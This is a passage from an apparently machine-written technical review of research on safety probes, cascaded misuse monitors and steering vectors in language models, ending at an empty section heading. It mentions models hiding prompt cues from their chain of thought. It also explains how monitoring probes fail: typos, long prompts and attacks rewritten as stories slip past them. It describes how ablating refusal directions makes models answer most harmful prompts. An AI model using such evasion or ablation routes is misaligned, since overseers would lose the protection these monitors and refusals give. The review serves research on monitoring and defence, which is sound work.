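Both probes flagged nearly all of the APIGen-MT conversations, possibly because attacks outnumber harmless examples among the tool-related prompts left in the training data, which would teach the probes to associate tool use with attacks. David and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and features specific to each dataset.

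Resetting the threshold for each new dataset doesn't solve the problem. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on the held-out data, the linear probe caught 39% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 97% on familiar data. A probe can therefore have an AUC above 0.8 and still detect harmful prompts poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a practical filter needs.

### The effect of where the probe reads

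A last-token probe can be sensitive to details that have nothing to do with harm, such as typing errors. David and colleagues changed about three characters per prompt, for example by replacing a question mark with a full stop or mistyping the last word. On familiar datasets, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUC fell by only half a point. A typo changes activations most at the mistyped word, and the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. When they appended a fixed text of some 30 tokens and trained the probe on activations after it, typos lowered recall by only 0.6 points.

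To improve transfer, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended to each input an instruction to classify it. They tested linear probes on nine harmful datasets, holding out each in turn. The instruction raised average AUC by nearly 4 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining the labels, raised AUC almost as much. But at a 1% false alarm rate, naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised recall in Llama by about 20 points, whereas the meaningless labels lowered it by 8.

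A difference-in-means direction fitted on all but one source of attacks was also tested on separating the remaining attacks from a shared pool of harmless prompts. Without any added text, the AUC was 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen, but only 0.74 in Gemma, where the directions for different sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With the classification instruction added, Gemma's average cosine similarity was 0.90 and its AUC was about 0.93. Even an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised its AUC to roughly that level.

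Gemma's cosine was low at one token, but a shared direction appeared a few tokens later. The direction for malicious prompts can therefore appear more or less constant depending on which token a researcher reads. These tests all used the same pool of harmless requests, so they show transfer to new attacks but not to new kinds of harmless request.

Surface cues may not fully explain why a probe performs worse on new data. According to David and Fomin, *When Benchmarks Lie* examined dataset-specific shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that they didn't cause the drop.

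### Probes in deployed systems

AI developers use probes despite these weaknesses because a probe needs only a small calculation on activations the model has already computed. Anthropic found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation. Developers often use probes in a cascade, where a probe checks everything and passes uncertain cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed such cascades.

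Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on the combined activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The mistakes of separate classifiers overlapped more with one another than with the probe's, so the probe is useful alongside them even if it isn't the most accurate detector.

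At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained and set thresholds without any long prompts, then tested on prompts with up to a million tokens, mostly computer code. Three of the probes made these errors:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
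|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Neural network, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The failure on long prompts in the first row comes from averaging, not from the direction. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only one part in 9,000 of a prompt with 900,000 tokens, so it barely affects the score when the rest is harmless code. The second probe learns its weights in the same way but takes the highest moving average, so a short harmful passage can trigger it, but so can an innocent passage that sounds suspicious. The third probe balanced missed attacks and false alarms better, but it still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

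Kramár and colleagues recommend varied training data as well as a better probe design. Reflection AI took that approach much further with a probe for its Beam model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages. The probe is nonlinear and carries information forward from earlier tokens. It detected 93% of harmful passages in new sessions, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 73% by reading the text.

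Even with so much data, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold varied between sources. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new data from four sources represented in training, the rate was 2.5% for synthetic sessions, 6.9% for sessions from deployment, and 9.6% and 19.3% for sessions from two outside suppliers, though the last figure is quite uncertain. On a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 0.56%.

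### Why successful transfer can mislead

A probe mainly transfers a partial ranking of prompts by harmfulness. Its threshold generally needs to be reset with examples from the new dataset, and it keeps any reliance on surface cues. Those cues can make transfer look better than it is, because harmful prompts in the two datasets may share phrasing. Good transfer is therefore evidence for a common harm direction only if a text-only classifier does clearly worse on the same transfer and the harmless prompts also sound dangerous. Tsatsos's OR-Bench test meets both conditions for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the probe's advantage over the text-only classifier was 0.20, but hardly meets them for Llama. Of these results, his come closest to showing that something beyond wording transfers, and they also show that its strength varies greatly between models.

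## Does steering with a borrowed direction change behaviour on new data?

Steering vectors borrowed from one dataset often change the model's behaviour on another, and some work about as well as vectors fitted on the new data. This is a harder test of transfer than probing, where the direction only has to rank new inputs correctly. But the effect of a borrowed vector varies widely from one input to the next, and the cosine between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether one can replace the other.

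### Measuring steerability

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined steering on individual inputs, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages over a whole dataset. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a trait such as sycophancy or a preference for immediate rewards. They ran each training question twice, once followed by each answer, and subtracted the activation at the answer without the trait from the activation at the answer with it. The steering vector v was the average of these differences.

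They then added λv at the last token of new questions and measured the model's propensity to choose the answer with the trait:

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 2 means adding v once raises m by about 2, which multiplies the odds of the answer with the trait against the other answer by e², or about 7. A negative slope means adding v tends to lower m, the opposite of the intended effect.

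Slopes differed widely between questions in the same dataset, and in several datasets nearly half of them were negative. Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training data so that the answer with the trait was "A" as often as "B", which meant the vector couldn't simply promote one letter. The models were still easier to steer when that answer had a particular letter, which varied by dataset. This letter preference accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

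### Carrying a vector to new prompts

One study tested transfer by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.89 in Llama-2-7B and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Steering was weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

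These correlations may overstate how well the vectors transferred. A rank correlation would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect on the new prompts, and datasets that are hard to steer in both settings also raise it. Relative steerability measures transfer more directly, by dividing the borrowed vector's slope by the slope of a vector fitted on the new prompts. If the borrowed vector's slope is 1.5 and the fitted vector's is 2, the borrowed vector has 75% of the fitted vector's effect. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, though the relationship was weak. If the relationship holds more generally, it is inconvenient for safety, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

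Tan and colleagues also explain why transfer matters for the linear representation hypothesis. Successful steering on the data used to fit the vector is evidence only of local linearity, and any smooth function looks linear if the changes are small enough. Only transfer can test claim (d), constancy. Their own transfer test was fairly mild, because it changed only the instructions around the questions.

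### Which datasets give reliable vectors?

Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training activations, using 36 of the same datasets and Llama-2-7B. Each training question i gives one difference Δ_i, and the steering vector v is their average. Directional agreement is then

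agreement = average of cos(Δ_i, v)

over the 250 training questions. The baseline is slightly above zero. Even 250 unrelated differences of equal length would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with v, because each of them contributes to v.

When agreement was higher, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way. A small example shows a possible reason. Suppose showing the trait shifts the activation by (1, 0) for two-thirds of the questions and by (−1, 0) for the rest. The average is (0.33, 0), a short vector that steers a third of the questions the wrong way. In Braun's experiments, about a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

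Steering also worked better in datasets where activations for the two kinds of answer were far apart along v, relative to their spread. This is encouraging for safety directions, since harmful and harmless prompts are often far apart along them. However, these datasets test attitudes through multiple-choice answers, not refusal in free text.

Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same trait had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar. For several kinds of prompt, the same datasets tended to be easy to steer, with correlations above 0.8 between prompt types. The correlations were much lower for individual questions, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while working on different inputs, and this may also be true of different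 refusal directions reported to have nearly identical effects.

In the same experiment, adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences much more consistent but didn't clearly improve steering. Perhaps the instructions added a similar difference to every pair, which would raise agreement without capturing the trait any better. Agreement seems to predict which traits are steerable when the method is held fixed, but increasing it isn't enough to make a trait steerable.

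Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction is a poor approximation to a non-linear representation. The results would fit equally well if a dataset mixed several traits, each with its own direction, and the average of those directions matched none of them closely. Tan and colleagues also raise this possibility. In the least steerable datasets, the two classes overlapped along v but not along the direction from a trained linear classifier. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the classifier was separating the same 1,000 activations it had trained on, which is nearly always possible in 4,096 dimensions.

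### Similar effects from dissimilar vectors

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample to the idea that a steering vector transfers only between datasets that have the same direction. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often chose that answer without mentioning the cue in their chain of thought. The researchers counted a chain of thought as faithful if it mentioned the cue, and built a steering vector from the difference between average activations in faithful and unfaithful answers.

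Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. Mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 10 points on BBH (reasoning problems) and 6 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). On MMLU, the share of cue-driven answers that concealed the cue fell from 31% to 5%, while the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before.

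A vector borrowed from another dataset worked about as well as one fitted on the test dataset. Across all three models, the borrowed vector's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the borrowed vector's effect on the dataset it came from. Some of the 0.97 correlation reflects noise, because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When Nguyen and colleagues measured them on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, partly because each half had fewer questions.

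In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from GPQA and MMLU had a cosine of 0.78. The BBH vector had cosines of only 0.15 and 0.04 with them, yet it increased mentions of the cue on MMLU. The researchers had chosen a different layer for each dataset, so the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the other two from layers 15 and 10. When they built vectors for the four types of cue at one common layer, using templated answers, the average cosine was 0.88. The BBH vector's low cosines may therefore be due more to the difference in layers than to the difference in datasets.

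A comparison within a single layer avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient descent to find vectors that made the model more likely to write a chosen sentence about the cue or about hints in general. At the same layer, the cosines between these vectors and the differences in means were at most 0.04 in absolute value, although their effects were similar. The cosines come from GPQA, where the effect in Gemma-3 12B was small and uncertain, which weakens this evidence too.

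Another possible explanation for why all the vectors work alike is that steering in almost any direction might make the model mention the cue more often. The effect depended far more on the test dataset than on the vector, and tripling the steering strength from 2.5 to 7.5 left the gain on MMLU at 26 to 28 points. If the vectors controlled honesty, stronger steering should probably have had a larger effect. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this explanation, but the researchers don't list that experiment.

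### From one language to another

Refusal directions give a cleaner test, because ablating or adding them has large effects. Wang et al. translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and fitted a refusal direction in each language. Most of their models refused harmful prompts in most of these languages. The exception was Yoruba, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmful prompts without steering, compared with 2% in English.

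Ablating the English direction greatly increased harmful answers in every language where the models normally refused. Ablating directions from German, Chinese or Thai had a similar effect, raising the rate of harmful answers to about 90% or more across the other languages. Adding the directions reduced harmful answers to almost none in most languages. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B answered 57% of harmful prompts without steering, 87% with the English direction ablated, and 28% with it added.

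Wang et al. also found that the directions were nearly parallel at the layer and token where they had fitted them, and they attribute the transfer to this. Despite the shared direction, protection varied by language. Harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two clusters. So the direction can be right even when prompts don't lie far enough along it to trigger refusal. This resembles the threshold problem that probes have on new datasets.

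Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba has very few resources for training language models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model answered harmful prompts after ablation of a direction from each language:

| Direction fitted in | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
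|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

In Bashkir and Tajik, the model answered most harmful prompts anyway, so ablation had little room to raise the figure. Ivanova therefore calculates what share of the remaining room each ablation used up:

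effect = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

On this measure, the English direction has an effect of 0.81 on Bashkir, even though the raw increase is only 10 points. Ablating the Tajik direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, an effect of 0.63, and from 5% to 33% in English, an effect of 0.30. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Bashkir direction did fail almost completely on English, and ablating it made the model answer fewer harmful prompts in Bashkir itself.

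At layer 30, the layer used for fitting, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from it, and the cosine between Bashkir and English was about −0.01. But similarity to English peaked at other depths for Bashkir (around layers 35 to 40) and Tajik (around layers 20 to 25). It is an open question whether directions fitted at those depths would transfer better.

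In the table, the English direction had a large effect on Bashkir prompts, but the Bashkir direction had almost none on English prompts. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction is borrowed. More plausibly, later layers use much the same refusal signal across languages, and some languages give a better estimate of its direction than others. The model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the refusal signal may contribute little to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts there. The fitted direction could then mostly reflect other differences between the prompts and errors in the machine translation.

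The account also fits Wang et al.'s results, since the directions that transferred well came from languages in which the models usually refused. All of these tests used translations of the same prompts, though, so they show that a direction can transfer between languages but not that it can transfer between kinds of harm.

### From one model to another

Two models' activation spaces have different coordinates, so a direction copied unchanged from one to the other has no reason to work. The probes that transferred to successor models are a special case, because those models had started from the same weights. For unrelated models, researchers can first fit a map between the two spaces. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used this approach to carry a safety direction from a language model to an image generator, in four steps:

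1. Fit a direction v in the language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a sidewalk with a bloodied corpse in the same place. Here v points towards "safe".
2. Run both models on 27,000 harmless texts, mostly captions and encyclopedia passages, and fit a map T that predicts the generator's activations from those of the language model.
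3. Apply T to v and rescale the result to suit the typical length of activations in the generator.
4. Add a multiple of this vector to every token while the generator processes a prompt.

The map never sees an unsafe example, so it can carry the safety direction across only if that direction obeys the same correspondence as harmless content. Poppi and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted an image as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. These are the shares of unsafe images with Llama-3.1-8B as the source:

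| Steering vector | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Fitted on the generator itself | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Borrowed, general linear map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Borrowed, rotation-like map | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

With the general linear map, the borrowed vector was nearly as effective as one fitted directly on the generator, and image quality was about the same. The results are most convincing for the two Flux models, where a random vector made little difference. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector removed over 40% of the unsafe images and lowered image quality, so some of the apparent safety in those models came from general damage.

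The rotation-like map gave the lowest rates of unsafe images, but in Z-Image-Turbo it also raised FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images departs from reference images, from 31.7 to 73.5. In Flux1-Schnell, this map gave fewer unsafe images than the generator's own vector and a slightly better FID. A borrowed vector can therefore steer better than one fitted on the target model.

Poppi and colleagues steer the image generator's text encoder, which turns the written prompt into vectors before a different component draws the picture. The direction therefore moves between two models that both process text, a smaller step than moving from text to images. The pairs also contrast safe with unsafe content, not refused with answered requests. The experiment supports the claim that models represent unsafe subject matter in corresponding ways, up to a roughly linear map, but it doesn't test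 whether the same is true of refusal.

### Effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Such side effects could be evidence that the behaviours share directions. Suppose a vector v, meant to change some unrelated trait, has length |v|, and d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Adding v changes the refusal score by

v · d = |v| cos(v, d)

If |v| is 10 and the cosine is −0.3, the score falls by 3, which might take a harmful request below the refusal boundary. If the cosine is zero, the score doesn't change at that layer, though v may still affect refusal through later layers.

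Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across 18 datasets, which cover topics such as refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and moral judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the aim of suppressing refusal, reducing hallucination or reducing bias. They summarise the unintended changes as

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)² over the datasets that were not the target)

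Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. If three scores change by +0.1, −0.1 and 0, their average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.08. The measure therefore counts an unintended improvement as heavily as a loss of the same size.

All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery and not pretending to be human, declined most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often worsened judgements of everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others.

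The link between refusal and moral judgement would make sense if both depended partly on a representation of harm. The political shifts are harder to explain by a shared direction, because their sign changed from model to model. Siu and colleagues describe their results without making claims about mechanisms. Their headline figures are the largest changes among many combinations of method, model and dataset, so a typical side effect is smaller.

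Steering could also cause side effects by damaging the model's general abilities. Siu and colleagues limited this damage by rejecting vectors that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary Alpaca instructions, but a vector can pass that check and still disrupt answers to moral dilemmas or political questions. Side effects also depend on how the vector is made, since optimised refusal directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less than differences in means did. An apparent link between two behaviours may therefore come partly from the particular vector, which picked up both behaviours from its training prompts.

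## Does linearity explain the transfer?

Linearity explains only part of the transfer. If safety is represented linearly in each dataset, each has a direction that separates its unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Whether that direction works on another dataset depends on how much of the difference between unsafe and safe prompts the two datasets share. This reference's own derivation, below, shows that a direction fitted on one dataset can give a high AUC on another even when the two differ a great deal. Steering needs a separate explanation, because pushing a model's activations along a direction can make it refuse prompts from a new dataset even if it encodes harm differently there.

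### How much two datasets need to share

Let v_D be the unsafe average minus the safe average in dataset D, and split it into two parts:

v_D = s + c_D

The part s is the same in every dataset, and c_D is whatever else separates D's two classes, such as topic, tone or length. This definition does not require s to represent harm. It could equally be a signal for refusal, or a style of phrasing that all the unsafe sets happen to share.

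For two datasets A and B,

cos(v_A, v_B) = (s + c_A) · (s + c_B) / (|s + c_A| |s + c_B|)

Multiplying out the top gives |s|² + s·c_A + s·c_B + c_A·c_B. If s, c_A and c_B are all at right angles, only |s|² remains:

cos(v_A, v_B) = |s|² / √((|s|² + |c_A|²)(|s|² + |c_B|²))

If the three parts also have equal length, the cosine is 0.5.

To get from the cosine to a probe's performance, we need to know how widely activations scatter around their class averages. Suppose they scatter equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 4 apart in each dataset. Let d_A be v_A scaled to length 1. Along A's direction, the distance between B's averages is

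v_B · d_A = |v_B| cos(v_A, v_B) = 4 × 0.5 = 2

The earlier formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the separation in standard deviations, then gives an AUC of 0.998 for B's own direction and 0.92 for A's. A's direction produces half the separation, but its AUC is less than 0.08 lower. Gupta and colleagues found cosines of 0.21 to 0.80 between refusal directions with and without tools. On the same assumptions, these would correspond to AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99.

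The loss is much easier to see at a low false-alarm rate. With a threshold that flags 1% of B's harmless prompts, A's direction detects 37% of the harmful ones, compared with 95% for B's own direction. David and colleagues' linear probe lost recall similarly on held-out datasets, although its average AUC there was lower than 0.92.

A's threshold can fail on B even when A's direction still separates B's harmful prompts from its harmless ones. Suppose that along A's direction, measured in standard deviations, A's safe prompts average 0 and its unsafe prompts average 4, so the midpoint threshold is 2. If B's averages are centred on the same point, at 1 and 3, the threshold catches 84% of B's harmful prompts and flags 16% of its harmless ones. But if all of B's activations are shifted 3 standard deviations towards "safe", perhaps because B's prompts are longer or use a different template, B's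 averages become −2 and 0, and the threshold catches only about 2% of the harmful prompts. AUC stays at 0.92, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

A shift like this could explain many of the misses in *False Sense of Security*, but not those of its worst Gemma probe, which ranked some harmless prompts above every harmful one.

Each dataset is perfectly linear in all of these cases. In the earlier example, where harm lies along (3, 4) in one dataset and (4, −3) in the other, s is zero and c_A and c_B are at right angles. If c_A and c_B pointed in opposite directions, A's direction could rank B's prompts backwards. Transfer depends on s and on how c_A and c_B relate, and linearity doesn't determine either.

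### Why more datasets help more than more examples

The same algebra predicts what happens when a researcher averages the differences from n training datasets. The part s survives the averaging, while the c's partly cancel out. Let p be the share of each difference's squared length that comes from s. If all the c's are at right angles to s and to one another, the cosine between the averaged direction and the difference in a new dataset is

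cos = p / √(p + (1 − p)/n)

With a separation of 4 standard deviations along each dataset's own direction, this gives the following AUCs on a new dataset:

| Share p that comes from s | 1 training dataset | 6 training datasets | 41 training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| One tenth | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

More examples from the same dataset reduce sampling noise but can't remove c_D, which is a real difference between that dataset's classes. Even with unlimited datasets, the cosine can't exceed √p, because the new dataset has its own component that can't be learned from the others.

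### Truthfulness as a test case

Researchers have debated truth directions for longer than safety directions, and have used more varied datasets. A truth direction separates true statements from false ones, or a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Many studies find one within a single dataset, so truthfulness is a good test of whether linearity is enough for a direction to transfer to other datasets.

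Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that models don't share a single linear direction for truth across tasks. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets of general knowledge, biology and mathematics questions. Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but mostly failed between those sets and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh also did much worse than probes trained on the seventh.

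Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a similar failure in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probe for LLaMA-2-7B was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA, where they had trained it, but 54% accurate on eight other datasets. When they trained on 41 datasets and tested on types of task missing from the training data, such as summarisation and sentence completion, accuracy rose to about 70%. In Mistral-7B, a difference-in-means probe reached 77%. Ten examples per training dataset worked about as well as 800, as the derivation predicts if unshared differences matter more than sampling noise.

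The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. If s makes up only a tenth of the squared length, six datasets recover part of the shared direction and 41 recover more, as in the table above. The tasks also differed, since Liu and colleagues used probes to tell supplied right answers from wrong ones, while Azizian and colleagues tried to predict the model's own mistakes. A model may represent that a supplied answer is false without representing that its own answer is false.

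Several of the arguments for orthogonality are also weaker than they look. Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", but the worked case above had a cosine of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.92. They also show that no combination of the probes from six tasks matches the seventh task's own probe. That would be true even with a large s, because the other six probes don't contain the seventh dataset's c. Finally, they argue that adding up separately trained probes works about as well as training on all the data together only because the probes are orthogonal, since overlapping probes would interfere. But probes that overlap positively would reinforce each other.

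Their last geometric argument is that sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's coordinates as possible, used almost entirely different coordinates for different tasks. This doesn't show that the underlying information is different. If many coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only some of them, and small differences between datasets can determine which ones it uses.

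### Linear in both datasets, reversed between them

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives the clearest example of a linear representation that doesn't transfer. It trains probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tests them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on either kind of statement classified that kind well from the early layers on. But between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on the plain statements had an AUC of almost 0 on the negated ones, so it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time.

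This would be expected if the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, since a match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. In the notation above, c_A and c_B are then opposites, and both are much longer than s. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the part that reverses with negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and the constant part about 0.1. By the middle layers the constant part dominated, and probes transferred well between the two kinds of statement.

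Probes still transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city claims. The model probably checks two cities by comparing two facts but has to count when there are five. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also rotated the direction, by almost 90 degrees in some layers. The classification instruction that David and Fomin added to their prompts had a similar effect. A direction that is constant at one layer and under one prompt may therefore change at other layers or under other prompts.

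### General and specific directions together

To reconcile the two camps, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

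One probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general direction exists, but a probe can do well on the datasets it was trained on even if they share no component. In the derivation, if s is zero and c_A and c_B are at right angles, a probe along c_A + c_B has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, which gives an AUC of 0.98 on both datasets. The test on unseen tasks by Liu and colleagues is better evidence for a shared component, as is the transfer among the five kinds of truth.

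The evidence for domain-specific directions is more direct. Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on several domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained again. After they removed the directions that several domains shared, new probes still distinguished true from false with high accuracy in the domain they were trained on, but were close to chance in the others. The new probes' directions correspond to c_D.

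Post-training can apparently also make the directions for different domains less similar. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Why an ordinary cosine can mislead

The worked case assumed that activations scatter equally in every direction. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in the data that Ying and colleagues used. Two probes can agree along all of these directions and still have a low cosine similarity, because their weights differ in thousands of other directions. Activations hardly vary along those other directions, so the weights there barely affect any score.

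They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data, a matrix that records how much activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes. Across pairs of datasets, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero between most pairs of truth probes, yet a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

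Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but the derivation extends to this case. Suppose both of B's classes have covariance Σ. The best linear probe for B then has weights w_B = Σ⁻¹v_B, and a probe from A with weights w_A separates B's classes by

w_A · v_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A) = (separation with w_B) × cos_Σ(w_A, w_B)

If the noise is equal in every direction, this reduces to the ordinary cosine and the result above. (They use the covariance of the whole test set, not of each class, which changes the values but not the ranking of probes on a given dataset.)

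Low cosines between directions are therefore poor evidence of separate representations. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that cosines between correctness directions from three sets of questions were at most 0.31 in all five models. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between cosine and transfer. The same caution applies to cosines between safety directions, and few papers weight those cosines in this way.

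### Steering and the shared response

Suppose a researcher fits a vector on dataset A and adds it to prompts from dataset B. What happens next depends on how the later layers respond to the push, whether or not B's classes differ along that vector. Let m be a refusal score, such as the logit of a typical refusal opening minus that of a typical answer. For a small push along d,

m(h + αd) ≈ m(h) + α (g · d)

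where g is the gradient, the direction in which the refusal score rises fastest. In general g depends on the input. If it is roughly the same for all inputs, any direction with a positive component along g raises the refusal score on every dataset, and it raises the score of harmless inputs just as much as that of harmful ones.

A direction from one dataset can steer the model on another dataset even when it separates that dataset's classes poorly. In a three-dimensional example, later layers convert only the first coordinate into refusal, so g = (1, 0, 0). The safe average of both datasets is (0, 0, 0), A's unsafe average is (1, 3, 0), and B's is (1, 0, 3). The two datasets' directions then have a cosine of 0.1. If each dataset's own direction again separates its classes by 4 standard deviations, A's direction separates B's classes by only 0.4, for an AUC of 0.61. Yet adding A's vector to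 a harmless prompt from B raises its refusal score by 1, as much as adding B's own vector would.

Ablating A's direction, by contrast, lowers the first coordinate of B's average unsafe activation only from 1 to 0.9, while ablating B's own direction lowers it to 0. This matches what Joad and colleagues found across kinds of refusal, where almost any direction could cause refusal but few could remove much of it. Ablation across datasets is the stricter test because it works only if activations on the new prompts have a large component along the borrowed direction.

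The vector v_D is also almost guaranteed to have a component along g. If a model refuses the unsafe prompts in a dataset and answers the safe ones, the average refusal score must be higher for the unsafe prompts, so g · v_D is positive if g is constant. The model could recognise weapons, fraud and self-harm through separate features, each connected to refusal, and adding a vector from any one category would still make it refuse requests in the others. Transfer of behaviour therefore shows that the categories share a response, but it doesn't show that the model encodes harm the same way in each.

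By the same argument, a direction found on data that the model doesn't refuse may transfer poorly, because the difference between classes may then have almost no component along g. This would explain why Ivanova's Bashkir direction barely affected refusal in English. Adding the English vector, however, reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian.

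### Do different vectors use the same machinery?

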